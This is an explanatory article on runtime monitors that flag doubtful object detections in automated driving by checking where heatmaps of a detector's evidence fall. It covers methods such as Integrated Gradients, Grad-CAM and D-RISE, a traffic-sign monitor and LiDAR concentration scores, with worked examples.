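# Checking object detections in driving with heatmaps of what the detector used

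## Object detectors, heatmaps and what the check compares

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes sensor data and returns a list of objects, each with a position and a label. Driving systems run detectors on camera images and on point clouds from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Detectors sometimes miss objects or report ones that are not there. Researchers have proposed a check for these false reports that runs alongside the detector. It works out which parts of the sensor data produced a given detection, shows them in a heatmap, and raises an alarm if the heatmap does not fit the reported object. If a detector reports a pedestrian but the detection depended on a shop awning ten metres to the left, something has probably gone wrong.

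Heatmaps are a common tool in explainable AI, the field that tries to show how networks arrive at their outputs. Developers usually look at them afterwards, to debug a model. In the check, software has to read the heatmap without a person, and quickly enough to be useful while the car is moving. Engineers call such a component a runtime monitor. Monitors that compare heatmaps are still rare. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a systematic review by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), lists four explainable monitors for perception, and only one of them, for traffic signs, compares heatmaps.

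### Unexpected braking

A false detection in the car's path can make the car brake. It is hard to say how often this happens on public roads because outsiders see the braking but not the detector's output.

The best-known complaints concern Tesla. On 16 February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) lists 354 complaints over nine months about an estimated 416,000 cars. By the time NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, it covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA had received 1,182 reports and Tesla 25,731, with some overlap, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). None of the reports involved a crash or an injury. Typically, a car on a highway lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in its lane. The driver then pressed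 the accelerator to override the slowdown. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road.

None of this shows that an object detector reported an object that wasn't there. NHTSA named no cause, but it noted that some of Tesla's data lined up with the company's move in mid-2021 from radar plus cameras to cameras alone, and that Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 to address the braking. Reports then fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Complaint counts are a rough guide at best, since NHTSA also saw them rise and fall with recalls and press coverage. NHTSA announced on 2 July that it had closed the inquiry, citing a low demonstrated hazard, as Reuters reported in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA added that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect.

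So the inquiry shows why people care about unexpected braking, but gives little indication of how much of it a heatmap check could prevent. Wrongly rejecting a real car ahead could also cause a collision, which is worse than the sudden slowdown that may follow if the check accepts an object that isn't there.

### What a detector outputs

An object detector first produces many candidate boxes for each image, many of them overlapping. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) represents each candidate as a vector with three parts: the corners of the box, an "objectness" score between 0 and 1 for whether the box contains any object, and a list of probabilities, one per class. Some detectors leave out the objectness score. The software then drops candidates with low scores and removes near-duplicates, a step known as non-maximum suppression.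 The remaining candidates are the detections, each with a box, a class label and a class score. The class score measures how strongly the detector's output favours the label, and it need not be a true probability. Any detection that reaches the rest of the driving system has therefore already been filtered once, and the heatmap comparison is an additional check.

Researchers judge detections against images in which people have drawn boxes around the real objects. They compare boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a labelled pedestrian box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and a detection of the same size sits 25 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6. This detection counts as a true positive if the benchmark's minimum IoU is 0.5, but as a false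 positive if the minimum is 0.7, even though the pedestrian is real.

"False positive" covers ghosts, which are detections where there is no object, as well as real objects with a poorly fitted box or the wrong label. The heatmap for a poorly fitted box may look normal, because the evidence does lie on a real object, such as a pedestrian. An experiment that counts all false positives together may therefore provide little information about ghosts.

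### Four ways to get a heatmap for one detection

For a network that classifies whole images, the obvious number to explain is the score of the winning class. A detector may return dozens of detections for one image, and a single heatmap for the whole scene would be no use for checking any of them. The software has to pick one detection and trace what one of its numbers, usually the class score, depends on.

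The simplest approach uses gradients. After the network runs once on the image, the software works backward from the chosen class score using backpropagation, which is also used to train networks. This gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Pixels with large values appear hot in the heatmap.

Plain gradients can be zero where a feature matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x′, for images usually a black one. It moves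 in small steps along a straight line to the real input x, takes the gradient at each step, averages, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the network's output and i is the index of one pixel. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x its full credit of 1. The exact values for all pixels always add up to the difference between the output at the real input and at the baseline, so a programmer can check whether the steps were fine enough.

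LiDAR point clouds have no fixed pixels, so *XC* (Gu, Abdelzad and Czarnecki, 2022) computes both kinds of gradient map on a grid seen from above, which the detector builds from the laser points. It makes a separate map for each predicted box.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward run partway, at a stack of feature maps near the end of a typical image network. These maps are coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. In two of the networks the paper used, the result was a grid of 14 by 14 cells for the whole image. A distant pedestrian could easily be smaller than one cell.

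Grad-CAM has a worse problem in detectors. It applies one weight per feature map across the whole image, so if six pedestrians stand in the street, all six light up, whichever one the software picked. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) instead keeps a separate, smoothed weight for every cell of every feature map, so the heat stays mostly on the chosen pedestrian. In crowds it can still leak onto the neighbours, and Zhao and Chan devised an extra training scheme to reduce this.

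Masking takes a more direct route: hide part of the image and see what happens to the output. In its basic form, occlusion, the software covers one patch at a time, reruns the network and records how far the score drops. Petsiuk and colleagues adapted the idea to detectors under the name D-RISE, which goes as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random masks, each from a 16 by 16 grid in which every cell is visible with probability one half. Enlarge each mask smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount.
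2. Run the detector on the image under each mask.
3. Among the candidates that come out, find the one most similar to the original detection. Similarity is the product of three numbers: the IoU of the two boxes, the agreement between their class probabilities, and the new candidate's objectness score. One low number is enough to pull the product down.
4. Add up all the masks, each weighted by its similarity. Regions that tend to be visible when the detection survives come out hot.

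The fourth source of heatmaps exists only in transformers, networks that cut the input into pieces and compute, in every layer, attention weights that set how much each piece feeds into the next stage. In many transformer detectors, each detection is computed from its own internal vector, and the weights that connect this vector to the pieces of the input form a map for that detection. Attention rollout, a variant, multiplies the weights of successive layers to follow the input through the whole network. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) includes rollout in its comparison of heatmap methods on detectors of AI-made pictures. Attention maps take almost no extra computation, but researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain an output at all.

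| Method | Network passes | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | one forward, one backward | |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations | |
| Grad-CAM | one forward, part of one backward | |
| ODAM | as Grad-CAM | about 2 ms per detection |
| Occlusion | one forward per patch, so 196 for a 14 by 14 grid | |
| D-RISE | 5,000 forward, shared by all detections in the image | 70 to 170 seconds per image |
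| Attention weights | none beyond the detector's own forward pass | |

The times come from different graphics cards, but that does not explain a gap this wide. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 2,100 in the time D-RISE needs to process one. Even ODAM would need about 60 ms to process 30 detections one after another, which is about two camera frames.

The slow methods have an advantage, however, because masking a region directly tests whether the output depends on it, while gradients and feature maps give an indirect estimate. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which a few backward passes suit quick inspection, but finding out what a model relies on requires changing the input. This trade-off concerns faithfulness, which is how far a heatmap shows what actually drove the output.

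Petsiuk and colleagues compared three of the methods on the detector YOLOv3. The hottest point fell inside the labelled object's box for 97% of detections with D-RISE, 73% with plain gradients and 52% with Grad-CAM. A check built on that Grad-CAM map would be unreliable, since the hottest point lies outside the box about half the time. The comparison favours D-RISE, because its similarity score includes the position of the box, while the other two methods explained only the class. Petsiuk and colleagues also ran a usual test of faithfulness, deleting the hottest pixels first and measuring how fast the detection degraded. Gradients almost matched D-RISE on this test (0.046 against 0.044, lower being better), so a map can apparently be fairly faithful and still put its hottest point outside the box. D-RISE was clearly ahead in the reverse test, which adds the hottest pixels to an empty image.

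### The check as a procedure

With a heatmap in hand, the rest is short.

1. The detector reports an object, with box, label and class score.
2. The monitor computes a heatmap for that one detection.
3. It compares the heatmap with what a correct detection should look like, and gets a number.
4. It compares the number with a threshold, which the engineers have set beforehand on labelled data.
5. If the number falls on the wrong side, the monitor flags the detection.

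How the car responds to a flag is a separate decision. It might drop the detection, wait for the next frame or hand control to the driver.

The studies differ mostly in step 3, which has two main options. One is to measure the share of heat inside the box by dividing the total heat within the detected box by the total heat in the whole map. Gu and colleagues use scores of this type, which they call "explanation concentration". This method is appealing because it needs only the map and the box, and the same rule works for any class.

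The other option is to measure how far the new map is from a reference map, a typical heatmap that the engineers compute in advance for each class. The traffic-sign monitor described in the review by Kuznietsov and colleagues does this with occlusion maps and Euclidean distance. It subtracts one map from the other cell by cell, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root.

The share of heat inside the box and the distance to the reference map can give different results. In a toy example, a pedestrian's box has four cells, two above and two below, and the reference map has heat of 0.4 in each upper cell and 0.1 in each lower one. A new detection has heat of 0.1 in each upper cell, 0.4 in each lower one, and none outside the box. Its share inside the box is 100%, but its distance to the reference map is 0.6, compared with zero for an exact match.

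The heat falls in different places for different classes. Petsiuk and colleagues averaged D-RISE maps over all detections of each class and found that the heat concentrates on the upper body for people but covers the whole animal for giraffes. For sinks, much of the heat lies above the box, because the tap is usually there and the annotators left it out. A monitor that measures the share of heat inside the box would therefore give sinks a lower score, whereas a reference map for sinks would already include the tap. But a reference map needs enough examples of every class, and somebody has to decide how to align a pedestrian seen from the front with one seen from the side.

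In 2017, before anyone proposed measuring the share of the heatmap inside the box for cars, Sundararajan and colleagues made the general objection that surroundings can be legitimate evidence. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, for example, the leaf also counted towards the label. They also could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a fault in the network from a fault in the heatmap method. The same ambiguity affects Det-LIME, a masking method for single detections of marine mammals. *Det-LIME* (2026) cautions that a map centred away from the animal does not necessarily mean that the explanation failed. A flag can therefore mean that the detection is wrong, that it is right and rests on context, or that the heatmap is bad, and the monitor cannot distinguish between these cases.

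### Five situations

How much the check can catch depends on where the heat falls and on whether the reported object exists. Five situations keep coming up.

1. The evidence lies elsewhere. Most of the heat sits outside the box, in one or a few places. Petsiuk and colleagues show a television that a detector labelled as a microwave because of what surrounded it. This is the case the check suits best, and both comparisons should respond to it. Correct detections that lean on context, like the sink with its tap, are the likely false alarms.

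2. The evidence is scattered. The heat spreads thinly over much of the scene and has no centre. The share inside the box is low here too. But scatter can also come from the method: Zhao and Chan found noisy backgrounds in D-RISE maps, and a noisy map of a good detection looks much the same.

3. The evidence is on the spot but in an untypical pattern. The heat is inside the box, in the wrong arrangement for the class, as with the upside-down pedestrian. Only a reference map can help. Petsiuk and colleagues built something close to this on purpose. They trained a detector on images with a blue dot at the top-left corner of every fire hydrant's box, then moved the dot away from the hydrant. The detector could now report a hydrant on empty background, and D-RISE traced the ghost to the dot. There is a catch, though. This detector's average map for hydrants also had a hot corner, so a reference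 map made from the same detector might well let the ghost pass.

4. The evidence is normal but the object is not real. A poster of a person, a reflection in a shop window or a lookalike has the features that the detector responds to, in about the right places. In the experiment with the blue dots, the detector also labelled a hydrant as a bottle, and the heat lay on the hydrant's top, which resembles a bottle top. Lookalikes are common on roads: *VISLIX* (2025), which presents a tool for finding and describing groups of errors in vision models, reports false car detections on trucks and buses and puts them down to shared shape and colour. The descriptions seem to be the tool's own guesses, but they are plausible ones. If the map looks as it would for a real object, neither comparison has anything to respond to.

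5. The detector misses the object. There is no detection, hence no heatmap and nothing to flag. D-RISE can make a map for a missed object if someone supplies the box, and for one overlooked backpack it lit up the straps. In a moving car nobody is there to supply the box.

The last two are limits of the idea itself, and a better heatmap would not remove them.

### Measuring how well a score separates true from false

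Suppose a monitor computes the share inside the box for six detections, and labelled data later reveal which were correct.

| Detection | Share inside the box | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | true positive |
| B | 0.8 | true positive |
| C | 0.6 | true positive |
| D | 0.5 | false positive |
| E | 0.4 | true positive |
| F | 0.2 | false positive |

No threshold gets all six detections right. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor flags only F, so it misses the error in D but raises no false alarms (alarms on correct detections). With a threshold of 0.55, it flags D, E and F, which catches both errors but raises a false alarm on E.

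Because the result depends so much on the threshold, researchers often report measures that cover all thresholds. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random true positive scores higher than a random false positive. The table has eight such pairs, and the true positive scores higher in all except the pair of E and D, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

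The AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve) focuses on the class being sought, which for a monitor is the false positives. Precision is the proportion of flagged detections that are false, and recall is the proportion of all false detections that the monitor has flagged. Suppose the monitor flags detections in order, starting with the lowest share. The first is F, which is false, so precision is 1. The next is E, a correct detection flagged by mistake. The third is D, the second false detection, so two of the three flags are right and precision is 0.67. Averaging the precision at F and D, a common way to estimate the area, gives 0.83. Guessing would score about 0.33 here, because two of the six detections are false.

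That chance level depends on how common the class being sought is in the data. Among the pedestrian detections that Gu and colleagues collected from KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings, only 7.1% were true positives. A random score therefore has an expected AUPR of 0.071 for finding true positives and 0.929 for finding false positives. On these data, a monitor with an AUPR of 0.93 at finding false positives would be no better than guessing, despite its high score.

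## Two early uses: charging posts and traffic signs

Some electric city buses recharge by pulling up under a charging post and connecting to its head. The driver has to line the bus up over nearly 40 metres, and a crooked approach can damage the equipment. Tomasz Nowak and three colleagues at Poznań University of Technology worked on a camera system to help drivers with the approach, and presented its object detector in *How to Improve Object Detection in a Driver Assistance System* (2019). They used heatmaps to find out what the detector misidentified as a charging post.

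Nobody had published a dataset of charging posts, so the team took its own pictures, which Nowak (2024) describes in a doctoral thesis, *Data-efficient and explainable machine learning in visual perception for autonomous vehicles*. About 2,000 images show a post on the university campus, always against the same background. Another 2,000 were taken at the factory of the bus maker Solaris, from the roof of a bus as it approached a post. The basic training set contained all the campus images and 1,000 of the Solaris ones, which is small and monotonous for a detector that has to work in a city.

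### A heatmap from the detector's own weights

The detector was a Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies them and adjusts their boxes. Nowak took the heatmap from the proposal stage. At each position in the image, the network has 512 feature values, which it combines into 24 scores, each a weighted sum of all 512. Twelve scores are for "there is an object here" and twelve are for "this is background", to cover boxes of different sizes and proportions.

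Nowak ignored the background scores and kept, for each feature, only the largest of its twelve object weights. With $M_j(x)$ for the value of feature $j$ at position $x$, and $P_{ji}$ for the weight of that feature in object score $i$, the heat is

$$H(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{512} \Big(\max_{i=1,\dots,12} P_{ji}\Big)\, M_j(x)$$

This takes one extra sum per position, with no backward pass or masking, so it needs much less compute than most of the methods described earlier. But it gives one map for the whole image, not one for each detection.

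The heat at a position can also be far higher than the best object score there, and it is never lower as long as the feature values are not negative. Suppose there are only two features, both with the value 1, and two box shapes. The first shape has weights of 3 and −3, and the second has −3 and 3. Both shapes score 0, so the scores give no reason to propose an object. But the heatmap adds up the largest weight for each feature and shows 6.

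This is useful to a developer because the warm patches include things that the detector almost mistakes for a charging post. Nowak points out that they can reveal likely confusions before any false box appears. A runtime monitor, however, needs the evidence for one particular detection. Heat on a passing bus in this map does not mean that the bus contributed to a detection elsewhere in the image.

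### Finding the confusions by eye

The researchers inspected the maps by eye. Nowak does not describe any software that compared a map with a box or raised an alarm. In one image, the detector mistakenly reported charging posts on a glass facade and on a bus, and the map was warm in both places. In another, it put a correct box around a real post, but the map was also warm over a crowd in the street and a bus that took up much of the picture. Nowak concluded that buses, cars and people shared many small features with charging posts, most of which a person would never notice, and that the training set needed more examples of all three.

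The team therefore collected pictures without charging posts from public websites. They made three enlarged training sets by adding 25, 100 or 500 pictures of buses and cars and the same number of people pictures, and trained the basic model further on them.

In one drive from the KITTI recordings, none of the 4,541 images contains a charging post. The basic detector reported 8,487 posts in them, nearly two per image. After training with the 1,000 extra pictures, it reported 207, or about one in every 22 images. In another test image, the basic detector drew two boxes of different sizes around the same post, with class scores of 93% and 95%. The retrained detector gave the better box 96% and the rough one 55%, so a threshold on the class score could remove the duplicate.

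However, more pictures did not always help. Adding only a few generally made the detector worse than adding none. The detector trained with all 1,000 extra pictures missed some posts that the one trained with 50 had found, even though its heatmaps highlighted the right places. The KITTI test cannot measure missed posts because its drive contains no charging posts, so a detector that never reported anything would get a perfect result.

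It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to the heatmaps. The false boxes on cars had already shown that cars were a problem, and Nowak found the poor result on KITTI unsurprising given how few cars the basic training set contained. Nowak does not report a fair comparison, which would have added 1,000 street pictures chosen without looking at any heatmap. The drop from 8,487 to 207 is therefore good evidence that adding pictures without charging posts helps, but weaker evidence that choosing them by heatmap does.

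The location of the heat is more worrying for an automatic check. When the detector reported a post on a bus, the heat was at the false box, so a monitor that measured the share of heat inside the box could well have accepted the detection. The researchers recognised the error because they could see that the object under the heat was a bus. This problem may be common. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) observe in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection* that ordinary heatmaps for detectors typically resemble the predicted box and therefore give only limited insight.

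The 2019 paper also proposes using the heatmaps when introducing the system at a particular bus operator. Still before regular service, engineers could look at heatmaps for images of the operator's own streets to see what the detector is likely to confuse there. The docking system described in the thesis used a geometric test for bad measurements. The software located known points on the post, compared them with a 3D model projected into the image, and rejected the result if the typical error was above 10 pixels.

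Inspecting heatmaps by hand becomes impractical with thousands of images. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) presents HUDD, a method that automates part of this work. HUDD takes images on which a network is known to have failed, computes heatmaps for the network's internal layers, and groups images with similar heatmaps. It then picks the unlabelled images nearest to these groups for people to label and add to the training data. The industrial partner in that work makes systems that monitor drivers for drowsiness and gaze direction. HUDD works offline and requires knowing which outputs were wrong. But it compares heatmaps by calculating the distance between them, instead of relying on a person's impression, and a monitor in a moving car can use such a distance too.

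### A reference map for every sign

Hacker and Seewig (2023), in *Insufficiency-driven DNN Error Detection*, put a distance of this kind into a runtime monitor. Here software makes the comparison. This is the traffic-sign monitor from the review by Kuznietsov and colleagues. It computes the occlusion map during operation and the reference maps offline, one for each category of sign. In practice, this means roughly the following:

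1. Before the car drives, engineers prepare a reference map for each category. An obvious way is to average the heatmaps of many signs that the network labelled correctly.
2. On the road, the network reports a sign, for example "speed limit 30".
3. The monitor covers the picture patch by patch to get a heatmap for the "speed limit 30" score.
4. It looks up the reference map for "speed limit 30" and calculates the distance between the two maps.
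5. A large distance counts as a sign of trouble.

The monitor has to choose the reference map by the label the network reports, because the true label is not available. If the network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the monitor compares the heatmap with the speed-limit reference.

Occlusion is slow on whole camera images but faster on a small picture of a single sign. If the picture is 32 by 32 pixels and each patch is 4 by 4, the monitor needs 64 extra runs for one sign, or 192 for three signs in view. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, report that Hacker and Seewig used a classifier with only five layers, so each run would take little computing power. The extra runs still matter because, as Kuznietsov and colleagues point out, a monitor must not take too long or use up computing power that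 the driving system needs.

### The distance on a 3 by 3 map

Suppose the monitor divides the picture of a sign into nine patches. The heat in each patch is the drop in the class score when the monitor covers it. For "speed limit 30", the patch with the digit 3 should matter most, because the red ring and the 0 also appear on other signs. If $h_k$ is the heat of the new map in patch $k$ and $r_k$ the heat of the reference map, the distance is

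$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(h_k - r_k)^2}$$

The numbers below are invented.

| Map | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | |
| Ordinary sign | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Sticker in the corner | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Correct sign, picture cropped off-centre | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.62 |
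| Correct sign, all heat halved | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.36 |

For the sign with the sticker, three patches differ from the reference, by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The squares add up to 0.56, and the square root is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.4, the monitor would correctly accept the ordinary sign and flag the one with the sticker.

It would also flag the correct sign in the fourth row of maps, where the pattern is correct but sits one patch too far to the right because the detector drew the box badly. Euclidean distance compares each patch only with the patch in the same place, so a small shift can increase the distance almost as much as a sticker does. Real maps are finer, and blurring them slightly would reduce this effect, but the pictures still have to be well aligned.

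The last row has the same pattern as the reference at half the strength. This can happen when the network's confidence in a sign is so high that covering any single patch has little effect. The monitor could divide each map by its total before comparing them, which would make the distance zero, but it would then miss that the overall level of heat was unusual.

The monitor compares where the heat is, not what the sign shows there, so some errors leave the distance small. If the network reads an 80 as a 30, the decisive digit is in the same place on both signs, and the heatmap may look much like the reference for 30. Confusions between similar speed limits would be hard to catch this way, and they matter a great deal to a car that adjusts its speed to the signs.

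### Combining the distance with other monitors

Hacker and Seewig combined the heatmap comparison with other monitors. Schotschneider and colleagues describe three groups, for robustness, interpretability and uncertainty. The robustness monitors deal with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a network. The heatmap comparison covers interpretability, and the uncertainty monitors deal with the network's confidence scores. A further model, called a meta-model, uses the monitors' outputs to predict whether a situation will trigger errors. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 calls such a situation a triggering condition.

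A meta-model doesn't need a fixed threshold for the distance, because it can combine the distance with the other signals. Suppose the network reports the sign with the sticker as "speed limit 30" with a class score of 0.98. The distance points to a possible error even though the score is high. If the network misreads an 80 as a 30 with a score of 0.55, the score may point to the error when the distance doesn't.

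A simpler design would raise an alarm whenever any of the three monitors does. But if each wrongly flags 2% of correct signs, the combined alarm could wrongly flag up to 6%. A meta-model trained on labelled examples can learn which combinations of signals accompany errors, if the examples resemble what the car will encounter on the road.

Hacker and Seewig tested the monitor on two public German datasets and on drives they simulated themselves. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has pictures of single signs, and the German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark (GTSDB) has whole road scenes in which a detector must first find the signs. They found signs with YOLOv2, an older detector from the same family as the one in the D-RISE experiments, and labelled them with the five-layer classifier. The heatmaps presumably explain the classifier and not YOLOv2, since there is one reference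 map per category of sign.

That makes this close to the check on object detections, but not identical to it. Schotschneider and colleagues list three kinds of events that the monitor is meant to capture:

- errors on ordinary inputs similar to the training data
- inputs unlike the training data
- adversarial perturbations

Ghost detections are not listed separately. A round advertisement that YOLOv2 mistook for a sign might count as an input unlike the training data. If the classifier has no category for "not a sign", it has to label the advertisement as some sign, and the monitor would then compare the heatmap with the reference for that sign. The distance between the two might well be large, but an advertisement that resembles a sign, such as one with a big number in a red ring, could produce a normal heatmap.

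Neither Schotschneider and colleagues nor Kuznietsov and colleagues report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for this monitor, or a separate result for its heatmap part. The case is therefore evidence that engineers can build the comparison into a sign-recognition system, but not that the heatmap catches errors the confidence scores would miss. Engineers could test that by training the meta-model with and without the distance and counting the errors and false alarms of each version.

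False alarms are a practical concern for sign monitors in general. In *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition*, Atif, Zoppi and colleagues added simulated camera failures to images from two public datasets and tested detectors of corrupted images and of likely misclassifications. The detectors rejected a very large share of the images that the classifier would have got wrong, but they could also reject images that it would have got right. There is no obvious reason why a heatmap distance would avoid this trade-off, especially as Kuznietsov and colleagues caution that heatmaps can be fragile and that it is hard to judge whether they are correct.

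### Why signs suit a reference map better than pedestrians

Traffic signs are about the easiest objects for this method. They are flat, so a change of viewpoint mostly stretches or tilts the picture without revealing a new side. Regulations fix their shapes, colours and symbols, and they usually stand upright. Once the software has cropped and resized the picture, the digit 3 ends up in nearly the same place every time. Nowak makes the related point that 3D models can be prepared in advance for standardised objects such as signs and traffic lights, but not for vehicles, which come in far too many shapes. A charging post of a known make is also fairly easy.

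Signs follow a pattern, but not every case fits it. A branch may cover half of a sign, and classifiers sometimes also use the background around a sign, which changes from street to street.

Pedestrians walk, sit, bend down, push prams and disappear behind parked cars. *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems* (2022) calls occlusion a common source of errors. Occlusion is also a problem for the reference map, because the network can only use the visible parts of a person.

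Averaging makes this worse. If a pedestrian's box is divided into an upper and a lower half, and each heatmap is scaled to total 1, a person behind a parked car may give a map of (1, 0), with all the heat in the upper half. A person whose upper body is behind a sign may give (0, 1). If the training data contain equal numbers of both, the reference map is (0.5, 0.5), and both correct detections are 0.71 away from it. A false detection with its heat spread evenly over the box has a distance of zero, so the monitor would flag the two real pedestrians before the false detection.

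Heatmaps for real pedestrians are not quite this irregular. Petsiuk and colleagues' average D-RISE map for people was clearly hottest on the upper body. But an average can have a clear shape even if many individual maps differ from it, and the monitor has to check individual maps.

One remedy is to keep several reference maps for pedestrians, for example for front views, side views and people partly hidden, and to measure the distance to the nearest one. Grouping the heatmaps of correct detections by similarity, as HUDD does with errors, could help find suitable references. Using several maps should reduce false alarms on unusual but real pedestrians, but it would also let more false detections through, since each added map is another pattern that a ghost could match by chance. Another approach is to look for body parts wherever they appear, instead of expecting heat in fixed places. The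 monitor in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023) uses such finer-grained information to find inconsistencies in person detections, but without a reference heatmap.

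## Share of the heatmap inside the box: a test on LiDAR detections

A monitor that measures the share of heat inside the box needs no reference map, so nobody has to decide what a typical pedestrian looks like. Gu and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada tested this measure on tens of thousands of LiDAR detections and compared it with the detector's class score. This is the most direct test of the heatmap check so far, because each heatmap belongs to a single detection and software does all the comparing. Gu and colleagues first presented the work in 2021 at a workshop on explainable AI for debugging.

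The test ran a detector on recorded drives and did not involve a monitor in a car. It computed the share of the heatmap inside the box for every detection and measured how well this share separated true positives from false positives.

### A picture made from laser points

Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018), in *PointPillars*, presented the detector that the test used. An image network expects a full grid of values, as in a photograph, but a laser scanner returns a loose list of points with a lot of empty space between them. PointPillars converts the list into a grid:

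1. The software divides the ground into squares 16 cm wide. All the points above one square form a "pillar".
2. It describes each point with nine numbers, which cover its position, the strength of the reflection, and where it sits relative to the rest of the pillar.
3. A small network turns the nine numbers into 64 feature values per point. For each feature, the software keeps only the largest value in the pillar.
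4. It writes these 64 values into the pillar's cell on a grid seen from above. The result is called a pseudo-image, and it resembles an aerial photograph with 64 colour channels instead of three.
5. An image network searches the pseudo-image and returns 3D boxes with labels and class scores.

With the LiDAR used for KITTI, only 6,000 to 9,000 pillars in a scene contain any points, so about 97% of the grid is empty. An empty cell has the value zero in every channel, which strongly affects the heatmaps.

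Gu and colleagues computed their heatmaps on the pseudo-image rather than the laser points, partly because they used Integrated Gradients, which moves in small steps from an empty input to the real one. With a photograph, the steps are darker versions of the picture, but a point cloud has no obvious half-strength version. However, each pseudo-image cell in their KITTI experiments covers a column four metres tall, so heat from a branch directly above a pedestrian's box counts as heat inside it.

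### Adding up the heat or counting the cells

The software computes how each channel of each cell affects the class score of the chosen detection. It then adds up the positive values in each cell to make one map, and the negative values to make another. If it summed them together, a cell with 0.4 in one channel and −0.4 in another would come out as zero, even though the class score is sensitive to that cell.

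Next, the software ignores every cell whose heat is below 0.1. What remains is the "significant" heat. Gu and colleagues then compute their explanation concentration (XC) scores in two ways. If $a_p$ is the heat of cell $p$, $I_p$ is 1 for a significant cell and 0 for any other, and $B$ is the detected box seen from above, the scores are

$$XC_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sum_{p \in B} a_p I_p}{\sum_{\text{all } p} a_p I_p} \qquad\qquad XC_{\text{count}} = \frac{\sum_{p \in B} I_p}{\sum_{\text{all } p} I_p}$$

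Suppose four cells inside the box have heat of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and two cells outside have 3.0 and 0.2. The heat inside is 1.8 out of a total of 5.0, so the share by sum is 0.36. Four of the six significant cells are inside, so the share by count is 0.67. A single very hot cell outside the box can make the detection look poor by sum, but it has little effect on the share by count. Gu and colleagues often saw a few such outliers outside the box, including in the heatmap of a correctly detected pedestrian.

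However, counting depends on the threshold. If the same map also had 94 faint cells outside the box, each with heat of 0.01, a count without the threshold would give 4 out of 100, or 0.04. The share by sum would fall only from 0.36 to 0.30.

Whether a monitor should resist outliers depends on what causes them. If the cell with 3.0 is an artefact of the heatmap method, the monitor should play it down. But the cell could also show the shop awning that caused the detection, which the monitor should find. We need data to tell which case is more common, and in the experiments the count usually did better.

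Gu and colleagues also noticed that cells at the edge of an object often fell just outside its box, so they enlarged every box by 0.2 m on each side. This margin affects pedestrian boxes much more than car boxes. Lang and colleagues use a standard car box of 1.6 by 3.9 m, and the margin adds 38% to its area. Their standard pedestrian box is 0.6 by 0.8 m, and the margin makes it two and a half times as large, so more than half of the area counted as inside the box is ground around the person.

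### One number with two meanings

A monitor uses the share by sum to judge a detection, but researchers also use it to grade heatmap methods and call it the energy-based pointing game. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, treats a higher share as a sign of a more faithful heatmap.

The share also varies a lot between heatmap methods. *G-CAME* (2023) proposes a method for camera detectors and compares it with D-RISE on detections that matched real objects. More than 65% of G-CAME's heat lay inside the labelled box, versus 18.4% for D-RISE. If engineers set an alarm threshold of 50% for G-CAME and then switched to D-RISE, the monitor would probably flag most correct detections.

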